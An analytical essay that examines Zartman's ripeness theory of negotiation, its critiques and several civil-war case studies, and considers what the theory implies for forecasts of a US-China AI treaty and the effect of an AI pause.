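# Can ripeness theory predict negotiations? The critiques, and what they mean for forecasts of an AI treaty

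## What ripeness theory says and why it is applied to AI treaties

Ripeness theory is an account of when the parties to a conflict begin serious negotiations. The political scientist I. William Zartman developed it from the early 1980s, mainly with civil and regional wars in mind. He argued that talks begin only when both sides believe that they are in a deadlock that hurts them and that negotiation could get them out of it. He called such a conflict "ripe". Diplomats had long used the word to explain why they would or would not attempt a mediation, but they seldom said how they could tell. Zartman tried to define it in a way that researchers could check.

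The same reasoning is now used in arguments about artificial intelligence. Officials and researchers disagree about whether the United States and China could conclude a treaty limiting the most capable AI systems, and about how an AI pause would affect the chances of one. An AI pause here means a halt or marked slowdown in developing more capable frontier models, whether one side adopts it alone, both agree to it or someone imposes it. Some people expect a pause to make a treaty possible, and others expect it to remove the reason for having one. Both forecasts depend on a view of what leads rivals to negotiate, which is the question Zartman set out to answer.

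### A painful deadlock and a way out

*Ripeness* (Zartman 2000), a chapter written for the US National Research Council, divides thinking about negotiation into two schools. The older school holds that conflicts end when the right proposal is found, either a compromise or a formula that leaves both sides better off. The other emphasizes timing. In this view, proposals for a settlement have usually been in circulation for years, and the parties take them up only once their attempts to get what they want unilaterally have failed and the failure has become painful. Zartman belongs to the second school but thinks that substance also matters, claiming only that good proposals achieve nothing until the moment is ripe.

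Ripeness has two elements. The first is the mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that each side believes it cannot escape by escalating and that hurts both, though not always equally or for the same reasons. A government that expects to win has a reason to keep fighting even if it is suffering. If it cannot win but is comfortable, it has no reason to act. Both sides must be hurting, because otherwise one can wait for the other to give in.

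The second element is the way out, each side's sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. The parties don't need a particular settlement in mind, but each needs some confidence that the other will reciprocate its concessions, which Zartman calls "requitement". In *Ripeness revisited* (2007), a later restatement, Zartman describes the stalemate as the push into negotiations and the way out as the pull.

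A ripe conflict often involves a catastrophe as well, though a conflict can be ripe without one. It may be a catastrophe that has just happened, one that the parties narrowly avoided, or one that they see coming. It gives them a deadline or shows them how much worse things could become. Zartman compares the stalemate to a plateau, flat and without relief, and the catastrophe to a precipice.

Ripeness theory rests on cost-benefit analysis. Parties on a painful course start to look for a less painful one, and the worse the pain, the better the alternatives look. Zartman also describes this in terms of game theory, as a change in the parties' perception from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best to fight on whatever the other does, because yielding alone is its worst outcome and mutual conflict only its second worst. In chicken, the order of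 those two outcomes is reversed. A party that sees itself in a game of chicken would therefore rather give ground than continue the conflict, but it would still much prefer the other side to give ground first, which is one reason why a painful stalemate need not lead to talks.

Zartman also appeals to prospect theory, the psychological finding that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. A government that has lost lives and spent money on a war will therefore tend to risk further escalation rather than accept the loss. As a result, the parties often reach deadlock late and through their own escalation.

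### The six propositions

Zartman condenses the theory into six propositions, which in plain words run as follows.

1. Ripeness is a necessary condition for negotiations to begin, with or without a mediator, but it is not sufficient. Without it serious talks cannot start; with it they may still fail to start, because somebody has to seize the moment.
2. A conflict is ripe if the parties perceive themselves to be in a hurting stalemate and perceive the possibility of a negotiated solution. This one is a definition.
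3. A mutually hurting stalemate has an objective side (casualties, costs, a front line that does not move) and a subjective side, and only the subjective side is necessary and sufficient for it to exist.
4. Ripeness exists where an observer can find the parties voicing pain, impasse and an inability to bear further escalation, can relate those statements to objective evidence of a stalemate, and can also find them expressing a sense of a way out.
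5. Once a conflict is ripe, a mediator's tactics can turn the moment into negotiations. If only the objective signs are there, a mediator can try to make the parties feel the pain of their position.
6. To carry talks through to a successful end, the parties must come to see what Zartman calls a mutually enticing opportunity, a settlement that attracts them in its own right. This too is necessary and not sufficient.

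The first of these applies only to "serious" negotiations. Armies sometimes agree to talk so they can rest and rearm, or to placate an outside power, and Zartman does not count such talks as evidence against the theory. The chapter concedes that sincere negotiations are hard to tell from insincere ones at the outset, and that negotiators may have mixed motives.

The third proposition has the largest consequences. It means that a mutually hurting stalemate exists only when leaders believe they are in one, however obvious the impasse is to everyone else, and that their belief is enough even if the evidence is flimsy. A conflict can therefore ripen early, before the worst has happened. Zartman's example is South Africa, where the government and its opponents negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because both saw a catastrophe coming, rather than because of the casualties they were then suffering.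 Zartman treats this as a striking case and expects most serious conflicts to ripen late, because leaders are more likely to perceive a stalemate when the evidence is overwhelming.

### El Salvador after November 1989

The civil war in El Salvador shows how the theory's parts work together. Álvaro de Soto, the United Nations official who mediated the peace, described the turning point in a passage that Zartman reproduces. Several earlier initiatives had failed. In November 1989 the rebel Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) launched the largest offensive of the war. Its fighters entered the main cities, including the capital, but could not dislodge the government.

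The FMLN had been reviewing its long-term strategy since 1988 and had begun to suspect that time was not entirely on its side. During the offensive, it found that it could not set off a popular uprising. The right-wing factions in government and the country's elites found that the army could not protect them, let alone crush the insurgents. De Soto wrote that, after the offensive, the idea took shape that neither side could win by force and that the pain of continuing had become unendurable. In his words, the offensive "codified the existence of a mutually hurting stalemate".

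This is a good illustration because de Soto traces the change in belief separately on each side and ties both changes to one event. He says much less about the way out. The passage also dates from 1999, a decade after the offensive, and uses Zartman's own vocabulary, so it can show what the theory means but is weak evidence that anyone could have used the theory at the time.

### What the theory covers

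Zartman limits the theory in several ways, and the limits bear directly on forecasting. It concerns the opening of negotiations, not their success. Critics often miss this, Zartman complains, and readers who want to know whether talks will end in an agreement need something more, which the sixth proposition only begins to supply. (The psychologist Dean Pruitt's readiness theory, a revision that treats each side's motivation and optimism as matters of degree, follows the process further into the talks.)

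The theory also cannot predict when a ripe moment will arrive. Zartman claims only that it identifies the conditions necessary for productive talks to begin, and he regards that as the most a social science can offer while people are free to make choices and mistakes. The theory therefore gives forecasters a reason to expect no serious talks when either element is missing, but the presence of both is not enough to predict that talks will occur.

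Ripeness theory also depends on conflict, and most of the cases behind it are violent, such as Angola and Namibia, Zimbabwe, Mozambique, Bosnia, and the war between Iran and Iraq. Zartman concludes that preventive diplomacy is unpromising, because ripeness is hard to achieve so far ahead of the damage, and that ripening a conflict may mean escalating it until it hurts. The ripe moment then becomes, in the chapter's phrase, "the godchild of brinkmanship". Escalation may also backfire, since pain sometimes hardens resistance. Zartman cites the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, when American pressure seems to have strengthened Iranian leaders' resolve to hold out. An attractive offer may occasionally take the place of the stalemate and draw parties into talks without much pain, though Zartman found few examples.

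### Two inferences about an AI pause

Writers on AI diplomacy often reason in a similar way without using Zartman's terms. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious for governments and companies to ignore. A crisis could bring that about, as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety, but the opportunity would be brief, so the paper recommends that governments draft treaty texts in advance. In Zartman's terms, the crisis resembles the catastrophe and the drafted texts resemble the way out. The fit is loose in one respect, because a reactor fire or a runaway AI system is a danger that states face together, whereas Zartman's stalemate is something that two opponents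 do to each other.

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, focuses more on the contest between opponents. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote before the US-China summit of May 2026, put China about eight months behind the United States. It argued that no effective safety agreement is attainable while Beijing thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating. In Zartman's terms, China still believes it can escalate out of its position. McGuire thinks Beijing might come to value a safety agreement if the American lead were wide and growing, or if there were an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within about nine months of that crisis.

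Premises like these lead easily to the first inference, that a pause would stall treaty talks. States negotiate when going on as they are has become painful and frightening. A pause makes it less so, because the dangerous systems stop arriving or arrive more slowly, and this reduces the pressure to accept a treaty with inspections and permanent limits. In terms of the two games, a pause means that having no treaty is no longer the worst outcome. The parties might then settle into what *Ripeness revisited* calls a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate", which leaves the future open and forces nobody to take a risky decision.

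Ronald Reagan made this argument about nuclear weapons in a 1983 speech in Los Angeles, printed as *Remarks by President Reagan*. A popular movement in the United States was calling for a freeze on nuclear arsenals, and Reagan objected that a freeze would "reduce Soviet incentives to negotiate for real reductions". He believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in important categories, and asked why it should bargain if a freeze would preserve its advantage. His argument is about leverage more than shared danger, and a pause in AI development can affect the two differently. A pause by the United States alone would take pressure off China by letting it catch up, whereas a pause by both countries would lower the danger for both while holding China in second place. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, favour a negotiated slowdown but think that it takes pressure to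 get one. They expect China to refuse any slowdown that keeps it in second place permanently and, to encourage a mutual deal, they want the United States to be ready to threaten China with what they call throttling.

The idea of a way out supports the opposite inference, that a pause could help start negotiations. Rivals who already fear where the race is heading may fail to talk because neither believes the other would ever stop. A pause gives them evidence that the other side might, since the side that pauses gives up something real. It also gives negotiators time to work out what to limit and how to check it, before a new model leads one government to believe it can win outright. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes nearly this argument in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,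 who had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

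Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version that begins with one company. A leading laboratory would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, define the halt in its own terms, and invite other companies and countries to help adapt the definition to their circumstances. It would resume training if nobody followed. Because both plans allow the race to resume, they would preserve some of the fear that, according to the first inference, a pause would remove.

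The first inference relies on the stalemate in Zartman's definition and the second on the way out, and both apply the theory by analogy. The United States and China are not at war over AI, and much of the pain lies in the future, which makes South Africa a closer precedent than El Salvador. Private companies also do most of the racing. In addition, the theory concerns how talks begin, while a treaty forecast concerns how they end. Talks can begin without leading to a treaty, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, advised its readers not to expect one from a US-China dialogue on AI planned for September 2026.

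Critics have raised three objections to ripeness theory as applied to wars, and these should be considered before the theory is extended to AI. The first is that the theory is circular. If the only sign that a conflict was ripe is that negotiations began, then the claim that negotiations begin when conflicts are ripe is empty. Zartman replies that ripeness has identifying signs that are separate from its results. The second objection is that analysts identify ripe moments only after they know which talks began. The third is that the theory depends on leaders' perceptions, which nobody can observe.

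## Whether the theory is circular

Critics call ripeness theory circular because an analyst who judges ripeness by how the talks went can explain any outcome, calling the conflict ripe if mediation succeeded and unripe if it failed. Several scholars raised this objection in the early 1990s, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

The psychologist Jeffrey Rubin put the circularity most bluntly in 1991: "a ripe moment exists, by definition, when efforts at de-escalation are successful!" (quoted in Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner, 2003, *Evaluating “Ripeness” and “Hurting Stalemate” in Mediated International Conflicts*). *Peacemaking in Civil War*, by the political scientist Stephen Stedman, came out the same year and compared four attempts to mediate an end to the war in Zimbabwe, three of which failed. Stedman quoted US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart's remark about pornography,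 "I know it when I see it". He wanted to keep the concept of ripeness but asked for more precision, so that it would become "more than a tautology".

Roy Licklider's complaint was about measurement. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, quotes a remark of 1993 in which Licklider calls the hurting stalemate "deceptively hard to work with" and difficult to turn into something measurable without tautology. (Zartman cites a different work, Licklider (1995), which is mainly about whether settlements last. It covers 91 civil wars and finds that negotiated settlements are more likely than military victories to break down, but only in wars over identity.)

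Marieke Kleiboer, who asked in the title of a 1994 article whether ripeness was "a fruitful notion", went further and proposed replacing it with willingness. Zartman objects that willingness repeats the part of ripeness that concerns perception and leaves out the hurting stalemate, the part that explains why parties negotiate. The objection has some force. The claim that parties negotiate when they are willing is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell a mediator what would make them willing. Kleiboer's notion does have one advantage, which is that willingness can come from a new leader or an unexpected offer as well as from pain. Zartman must either find the pain in every such case or admit an exception.

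### Zartman's reply and his concession

Zartman answers that these critics confuse ripeness with its results, which are not part of his definition. One of his examples is the civil war in Burundi, which was still going on when he wrote. Researchers would ask whether rapid shifts in the military balance had led both sides to see a hurting stalemate, and whether authoritative spokesmen on each side thought the other was ready to look for a solution. Or they might find that one side still believed in a decisive victory, in which case mediation was bound to fail. They could investigate all this without knowing how the war would end.

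The reply is that the theory can be refuted even though Zartman does not predict dates. He offers what he calls analytical prediction, which identifies the elements needed before productive negotiations can open. Serious talks in a war that one side was confident of winning would therefore show the theory to be wrong.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, Zartman admits that he cannot help people foresee a hurting stalemate. Discussing parties who respond to pain by fighting harder, he writes that "nothing (other than tautological definitions) indicates when it will occur". A government under pressure usually tries to break out before it gives in, and defining the turning point as the moment when it stops trying would only give the event another name. The admission does not contradict his reply, which claims that the theory helps people recognize a perceived stalemate once it exists. But a forecaster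 who wants to know whether talks will open next year must first work out what the leaders will believe next year, and the theory offers little guidance on that.

Schrodt and colleagues think that Zartman gives up too much here. They agree that nobody can analyze leaders' psychology in advance, but they regard measurable signs, such as the level of violence, as a reasonable basis for identifying ripeness, as long as researchers don't expect certainty. Relying on such signs makes the theory easier to test but also changes it. For Zartman, a stalemate exists only if the parties perceive it. If talks opened without the expected pattern of violence, a defender could still say that the leaders had perceived a stalemate.

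### Three complaints under one name

The word "tautology" covers three complaints in this debate, and a theory can have one of these faults without having the others.

The most obvious form of circularity is a definition that includes the result, as Rubin's sentence does. If a ripe moment is defined as one in which de-escalation succeeds, then it is true by definition that de-escalation succeeds only in ripe moments, just as it is true by definition that all bachelors are unmarried. Anyone can check for this fault by reading the definition, and Zartman's definition of ripeness does not have it.

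Zartman's account of how talks succeed is more open to the charge of circularity. It requires the parties to see a mutually enticing opportunity, which *Ripeness revisited* defines as a formula for resolution that they see as meeting their needs and interests better than the status quo. Parties who see a formula that way have more or less accepted it. Zartman admits that the definition is "conclusionary" and likens it to the standard definition of power as the ability to move another party in an intended direction, which he also calls tautological. He defends his definition as a way of explaining agreements rather than predicting them. This makes the theory less useful for forecasting an AI treaty, because a treaty is a successful end to talks, and the theory is closest to being circular when it explains how talks succeed.

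A claim with properly defined terms can still be irrefutable if the people who use it reinterpret every case that seems to contradict it. Schrodt and colleagues mainly accuse analysts of doing this. They argue that analysts typically assume any mediation that began or succeeded must have come at a ripe moment, and treat failures as what Louis Kriesberg called "timing errors". Finding this fault requires looking at how analysts handle cases that seem to go against them, because the definition alone will not reveal it.

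Zartman asks about Burundi while the answer is still open, but he judges Bosnia, and Ethiopia and Eritrea, when everybody already knew how the mediation had turned out. He writes that research would be required to learn why Bosnia was not ripe in the summer of 1994 and was ripe in November 1995, and that research would show that there had been no chance of a mediated settlement between Ethiopia and Eritrea in the early 1980s or early 1990s. He cites studies of these conflicts, but he states his conclusions first and leaves it to research to account for them.

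The remaining complaint is that a claim may be true but uninformative. Oxygen is a necessary condition for war, since soldiers have to breathe, but knowing this doesn't help anyone forecast one. A necessary condition is useful only if it is sometimes missing and people could have doubted that it was necessary. The way out does poorly on this test, because a party that thinks a negotiated solution is possible, and that the other side is willing to look for it, is already close to negotiating. The hurting stalemate does better, because many people believe that goodwill or a well-drafted proposal can start negotiations without any pain. Kleiboer's substitution would therefore make the theory less informative, since it removes the element that somebody might dispute.

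How often conflicts are ripe also matters. Görzig and Hofmann (2016), in *The Hurting Way Out*, accept Zartman's reply on tautology but ask whether more than half a century of conflict between Israelis and Palestinians can have contained no ripe moment. If it contained several, the parties and a long series of mediators failed to seize them, and knowing that a conflict is ripe would tell a mediator rather little. Görzig and Hofmann conclude instead that ripe moments are very hard to reach, because a shared sense of stalemate and an acceptable way out work against each other. When Israel makes a generous offer, they argue, the Palestinian factions compete over it. A faction excluded from the talks, such as Hamas, has a reason to wreck the deal and also concludes that Israel could yield more, so the factions do not all perceive a stalemate at the same time. A poor offer unites them and makes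 a shared sense of stalemate more likely, but it gives them no acceptable way out. Whether this account of the Palestinians is right is a question of fact, which the definition of ripeness cannot settle.

### The one combination that would refute the theory

A conflict can be ripe or unripe, and serious talks can begin or fail to begin, which gives four combinations.

| | Serious talks begin | No serious talks begin |
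|---|---|---|
| **Ripe:** both sides perceive a hurting stalemate and a way out | Fits the theory. Zartman puts Angola and Namibia in 1988 here. | Fits the theory. Nobody seized the moment. |
| **Unripe:** at least one of these perceptions is missing on at least one side | Refutes the theory. | Fits the theory. Zartman puts Southern Sudan in the early 1990s here. |

Three of the four combinations fit the theory because Zartman says that ripeness is necessary for serious talks but not sufficient. Only two would fit Rubin's formula, which equates ripeness with success and so rules out a ripe conflict in which nothing happens. Zartman accepts that such conflicts occur, so his theory is consistent with Walter's observation that military stalemates in civil wars often do not lead to negotiations. He attributes some of the resistance to "true believers", for whom suffering justifies the struggle,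 but concedes that no independent, non-tautological characteristics identify the cultures in which they flourish. This concession would be a serious problem if he claimed that a painful stalemate always produces talks. Because he does not, it means only that he has not fully explained an outcome his theory allows.

Successful cases do not do much to support Zartman's theory either. In Angola, a bloody military stalemate in 1987 and 1988 was followed by face-to-face talks, much as Zartman would expect. But someone who thought that talks depend mainly on patient mediators could accept the same account, since the US diplomat Chester Crocker had been mediating for years. Only cases in the lower left cell would count against the theory, so a critic has to find serious talks that opened while one side still expected to win, was not suffering, or saw no prospect of a deal.

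### How a defender can empty the cell

There are several ways to move an awkward case out of that cell, and each of them is sometimes justified.

The most common way to defend the theory when talks take place in an unripe conflict is to say that they were not sincere. Zartman needs a qualifier of this kind, and he points out that many theories have to separate a real event from one that only looks like it. But he admits that sincerity is hard to judge at the outset, and his theory is about how talks begin. He then says that the search for an agreed outcome cannot begin without a ripe moment. If an analyst infers from this that any talks in an unripe conflict must have been insincere, the argument is circular again, because it now uses ripeness to define serious talks rather than using serious talks to define ripeness. A forecaster who had called the contest between the United States and China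 over AI unripe could defend the forecast in the same way, by dismissing any dialogue that followed as insincere.

Zartman also allows an attractive offer to take the place of the stalemate in rare cases, which gives the theory another way to escape counterexamples. His main example is the Madrid peace process on the Middle East, which he says began from a tiring deadlock rather than a painful one. Madrid seems to belong in the lower left cell. Zartman treats it as a poorly understood exception, and hopes that theorists will one day develop the attractive offer as "the other entry door to negotiation", with the hurting stalemate as one of two necessary conditions. But if either condition can lead to negotiation without the other, neither is necessary. The necessary condition would be that the parties are either in pain or drawn by something better, which is close to saying that they negotiate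 when they prefer to negotiate.

In *Ripeness revisited* Zartman considers counting such openings as an expansion of the way out, though he insists that they seldom matter much. This does not solve the problem, because the definition would drop the requirement for a stalemate in exactly the cases that lack one. It would be simpler to say that a hurting stalemate is usually necessary. A few exceptions would not refute that claim, and a forecaster could still use it, though not to rule anything out entirely.

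Perception is the theory's most flexible term. A perceived stalemate counts however weak the evidence behind it, so a defender who finds no objective signs of a stalemate can still say that the parties perceived one. If there is no record of that perception either, the defender can infer it from the fact that the parties negotiated, and then no case could ever count as a counterexample.

Bosnia shows how easily the reasoning can become circular. In the autumn of 1995 the Croats and the Bosnian government were gaining ground against the Serbs. The American negotiator Richard Holbrooke told the Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegović, that their federation had probably reached its point of maximum conquest and should consolidate. Zartman counts this as a hurting stalemate, because the Serb setback was temporary and the Croats could not sustain their advance. But the definition depends on how Izetbegović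 himself saw the situation, and Holbrooke would hardly have needed to press the point if Izetbegović had already seen it that way. Zartman can reply that mediators sometimes create the perception, and that Holbrooke had done so by November. Perhaps he had, but we can't infer that from the fact that Izetbegović took part in the negotiations.

The refinements that Zartman credits to Stedman loosen the term further. In Zimbabwe, Stedman found that only some of the parties had to perceive a hurting stalemate, and that a party's foreign patrons might be the ones who perceived it. Both findings may be correct, but they give a defender of the theory more people whose beliefs could make a conflict ripe, unless the researcher decides beforehand whose beliefs count.

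### Coding rules that would keep it open

The remedy is to write down the rules for classifying cases before looking at what happened. Walter's study of 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990 offers a possible model for classifying talks as serious. Talks counted only if the parties met face to face and discussed issues relevant to ending the war, apparently in good faith. Walter inferred good faith from behavior that required some sacrifice, such as accepting outside supervision, publicly announcing important concessions, or staying in lengthy negotiations. Meetings did not count if delegates refused to speak to each other or set ridiculous preconditions.

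By these rules, seventeen of the wars had real negotiations, and sixteen of those produced at least a draft ceasefire. Nine of the seventeen still ended in outright victory for one side. An analyst who judged sincerity by success would have discarded those nine. Walter keeps them and argues that they ended this way for a reason unrelated to ripeness, because the parties could not safely disarm without an outside power to guarantee their protection.

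The rules would need changes before anyone used them to test Zartman's theory. Walter also requires that both sides had enough bargaining power to extract important concessions, which sensibly excludes negotiated surrenders. But a rough balance of power is a large part of what makes a stalemate, so a researcher who kept this requirement would select talks that were likely to look ripe. The requirement of long participation is also a problem, because nobody can know when talks open how long the sides will take part.

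Walter counts a war as a military stalemate when neither side can make noteworthy advances because of the other's strength and neither believes this will soon improve. This definition does not refer to negotiations, so it answers Licklider's worry about tautology reasonably well. It does not cover the way out or pain, which Walter measures separately, for example by the length of the war and the number of battle deaths. In doubtful cases, Walter followed the consensus of historians, who knew how the wars had ended.

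A proper test of ripeness would therefore have to specify in advance whose statements count, how much pain is enough, and whether an attractive offer can substitute for a stalemate. It would also have to use only evidence from before the talks. Suppose coders read what the leaders on both sides said over six months, and class the conflict as unripe because one government was still telling its generals to expect victory within the year. Talks then open, and both sides accept supervision and announce concessions that lose them support at home. This case goes in the lower left cell. It can be reclassified if a document from before the talks shows that the government had privately given up hope of winning, but the talks themselves don't count as evidence of that.

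Pruitt (2005), in *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, replaces the necessary states with variables. A weakly motivated party may still come to the table occasionally, so this version can't rule out any particular negotiation, and no single doubtful case, such as Madrid, can refute it. The evidence against it would be a large set of conflicts in which stronger motivation did not make talks more likely.

### What remains of the charge

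Zartman's reply refutes the claim that ripeness is circular by definition. A researcher can ask what two governments believe without knowing whether they will negotiate, and the answer could count against the theory. The reply does not refute the objection of Schrodt and colleagues, which is about how people use the concept. If analysts decide after the event which talks were sincere, which offers were exceptional and what the leaders must have been thinking, no case can count against the theory, and its successes are weak evidence for it. The only way to tell whether a particular analyst judged ripeness independently of the outcome is to check what that analyst knew and when.

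## Case studies and the problem of hindsight

Most of the evidence for ripeness theory comes from case studies, and the researchers usually knew how the talks had turned out before they decided whether the conflict had been ripe. Zartman recognized this difficulty in a 1989 passage, quoted by Amer (2007) in *The Resolution of the Cambodian Conflict*. He wrote that the ripe moment stands out conceptually, but "in reality it is buried in the rubble of events", and that people may recognize it only after it has passed. Schrodt and colleagues think recognizing it afterward is not good enough for a mediator, who has to identify the conditions while they are developing.

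### Why successful talks are not enough

Suppose a researcher studies ten conflicts in which serious talks opened and finds that all ten were ripe. This gives some support to the claim that ripeness is necessary for serious talks to open.

A forecaster needs to know how often talks follow when a conflict is ripe. Suppose that, besides the ten successes, there were ninety conflicts in which serious talks never opened. If none of the ninety was ripe, ripeness would predict talks perfectly. If all ninety were ripe, the chance of talks in a ripe conflict would be one in ten, the same as for any conflict in the set, and ripeness would predict nothing. The ten successes look the same in both situations, so adding more successes doesn't solve the problem, which social scientists call selection on the outcome.

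Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a known outcome was, can distort even a well-chosen set of cases. Leaders in a long war express both exhaustion and defiance, and a historian who knows that talks followed is likely to give more weight to the exhaustion. Participants' memories have a similar effect. *The Good Friday Agreement* (2019), a study of the 1998 settlement in Northern Ireland, warns that vivid first-hand accounts may lead readers to give individuals too much credit. At some point, somebody has called almost every major participant indispensable, including an agent of the British security service MI5.

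A fair test would therefore include conflicts in which talks failed or never began, and would use judgements that people recorded before they knew the result. It would also compare those judgements with a simple rule, such as predicting that whatever happened last year will happen again.

### Northern Ireland's long stalemate

In Northern Ireland, republicans wanted a united Ireland and unionists wanted to remain in the United Kingdom. The violence began in the late 1960s and largely ended with the Good Friday Agreement. In 2006 the political scientist Eamonn O'Kane compared each of Zartman's six propositions with the peace process. In *Ripe moments for Exiting Political Violence*, Connolly and Doyle (2015) summarize his argument and try to answer it.

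O'Kane's main objection is that the conditions that supposedly made peace possible in the 1990s had already existed for about twenty years, since a military stalemate had emerged by the early 1970s. Zartman allows for ripe moments that nobody seizes, but a condition present throughout cannot explain why the breakthrough came when it did. O'Kane also objects to the propositions about perception and evidence. Information during a conflict is so imperfect, and analyses of it so subjective, that he doubts anyone could establish that a ripe moment existed. He concludes that the theory cannot predict when a conflict is ready for resolution and that mediators should keep looking for movement from the parties, in the hope of an eventual breakthrough.

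The argument about timing relies on the military situation, whereas Zartman's definition depends on what leaders believed. Connolly and Doyle therefore examine beliefs, using only sources available at the time. They compare the Good Friday Agreement with the Sunningdale Agreement of 1973 and the Anglo-Irish Agreement of 1985, neither of which ended the conflict. For each main party, they ask how strongly its leaders perceived a hurting stalemate, whether those leaders recognized their opponents as negotiating partners, and whether they saw a way out. They also ask what the leaders thought their opponents believed, and whether the leaders expected to keep their own supporters during negotiations.

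The Sunningdale agreement set up a government shared between moderate unionists and moderate nationalists. The British and Irish governments and the main nationalist party supported it, but speeches and party papers from the summer of 1973 already showed strong unionist opposition. Within four weeks of the agreement, the ruling council of the main unionist party rejected it by 53 to 47 per cent, and by the end of May 1974 the agreement had collapsed during a general strike. In 1985 the two governments negotiated without the unionists and without Sinn Féin, the party allied with the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Connolly and Doyle conclude that neither moment was ripe.

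Connolly and Doyle find a real change in the early 1990s. A policy document that Sinn Féin relaunched in 1989 gave the Irish government no significant role in a settlement, but its 1992 successor put that government at the center of any peace process. The republican weekly newspaper gradually stopped calling the Republic of Ireland by the pejorative term "Free State" and began to write of the "Irish government". Britain's Northern Ireland secretary, Peter Brooke, said publicly in November 1989 that the IRA could not be defeated militarily. Connolly and Doyle judge that Sinn Féin became ripe in 1990 at the earliest, and not strongly so until 1992.

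This is a fairer design than most, because it includes failed agreements and excludes later memoirs from the test. It also answers O'Kane's point about timing, since a military stalemate may last for decades before the leaders on both sides accept it. But Connolly and Doyle knew which agreement had succeeded when they chose and weighed their documents, and they set no threshold for how much of each belief was enough. The question about keeping supporters is also close to the question of whether an agreement will survive.

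Public sources from the time have gaps too. Sinn Féin's contacts with the British government were secret, so Connolly and Doyle cannot tell when the party came to think the government was open to talks. They also find no public evidence that the British government thought the IRA had accepted a stalemate, although they set out to measure this belief. An analyst who applied their method in 1992 would have missed some of what mattered most, which supports O'Kane's doubts about prediction.

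If the conflict was unripe at the time of Sunningdale, as Connolly and Doyle say, then serious talks began without ripeness. In 1973 unionist leaders negotiated with the Irish government for the first time, signed an agreement and joined a power-sharing executive that split their party, so it is hard to dismiss the talks as insincere. Zartman could reply that the IRA was absent, so the talks were not between the parties to the armed conflict. If that reply fails, ripeness helps to explain which agreement lasted, but it was not necessary for talks to begin.

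### Cambodia's three conflicts

Amer's study of Cambodia is a direct example of selection on the outcome, since he chose the case partly because the conflict had been formally resolved. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in late 1978, overthrew the Khmer Rouge government and supported a new one. The Khmer Rouge and two non-communist groups kept fighting with backing from China and the United States, while the Soviet Union backed Vietnam and the new government. The war formally ended with the Paris agreements of October 1991.

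Amer collects Zartman's definitions from works published between 1989 and 2001 and applies them at three levels: the Cambodian factions, the countries of the region, and the great powers. He finds no hurting stalemate among the factions after Vietnam withdrew its last troops in September 1989. Neither side could defeat the other, but neither faced defeat or found its situation unbearable. They may have worried about losing their patrons. China and Vietnam were repairing their relations in the summer of 1991 and had less reason to pay for a war in Cambodia. Between late June and September, after months without progress, the factions agreed to stop receiving foreign military aid, to demobilize 70 per cent of their forces and to have Prince Norodom Sihanouk head a joint council.

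Amer concludes that ripeness "may have some explanatory value" among the factions, but none at the other two levels and none overall. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on a framework for peace in Cambodia in August 1990. Their relations were improving and they wanted to remove the issue from their agenda, but they were not in a painful deadlock over it. Their agreement is a closer parallel to a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI than the fighting between the factions is, and it suggests that great powers sometimes compromise for reasons that have little to do with pain.

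The favorable half of the verdict is weak because of how Amer dates the factions' change of mind. He infers from the agreements they reached between June and September 1991 that they must have begun to see a stalemate looming then. He acknowledges that the leaders' perceptions are hard to establish, but he offers no independent record of what they believed, so the explanation is circular.

The unfavorable half depends on a strict reading of "hurting". Amer looks for a threat of outright defeat or an unbearable situation, whereas Zartman's definition requires only a painful deadlock. Peter Wallensteen, who studied the same conflict, thought the stalemate was uncomfortable and did hurt, though only indirectly. Amer also tests whether ripeness explains why the war was resolved, while Zartman's theory is about why talks begin. Sihanouk had met the Cambodian prime minister, Hun Sen, in late 1987,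 and the factions attended regional meetings in Indonesia in 1988, 1989 and 1990. If those talks were serious, they began well before the earliest date at which Amer finds anything like a hurting stalemate.

### Six mediations and one ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh

Armenians and Azerbaijanis fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region of Azerbaijan, from 1988 until a ceasefire in May 1994. In *Hurting Stalemate or Mediation?*, Mooradian and Druckman (1999) tested whether mediation or heavy fighting had brought about the ceasefire. They recorded nearly 4,000 events from 1990 to 1995 and coded each from +3 (a significant step toward peace) to -3 (substantial violence against an adversary). They then compared the level of violence before and after each of six mediation attempts, and before and after the intense combat from April 1993 to February 1994.

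The level of violence did not change after any of the six mediations. It did change after the period of heavy combat, and Mooradian and Druckman conclude that a mutually hurting stalemate is a condition for a ceasefire. Caucasus Edition's *Unripe for Peace, Ripe for War* cites their estimate that about 15,000 of the war's 25,000 deaths occurred in 1993 and 1994.

The study has an advantage over those of Northern Ireland and Cambodia because it compares several failed attempts with the eventual ceasefire in a single war, using the same scale throughout. This comparison is good evidence that mediation alone did not reduce the violence. It is weaker evidence for ripeness, because events show what armies did, not what their leaders believed. Other things also changed between early 1993 and the spring of 1994. Azerbaijan got a new president, and Armenian forces captured a belt of Azerbaijani territory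 around the region, which they still held when the fighting stopped. The Armenians may have stopped because they had most of what they wanted, in which case the ceasefire followed a victory rather than a stalemate.

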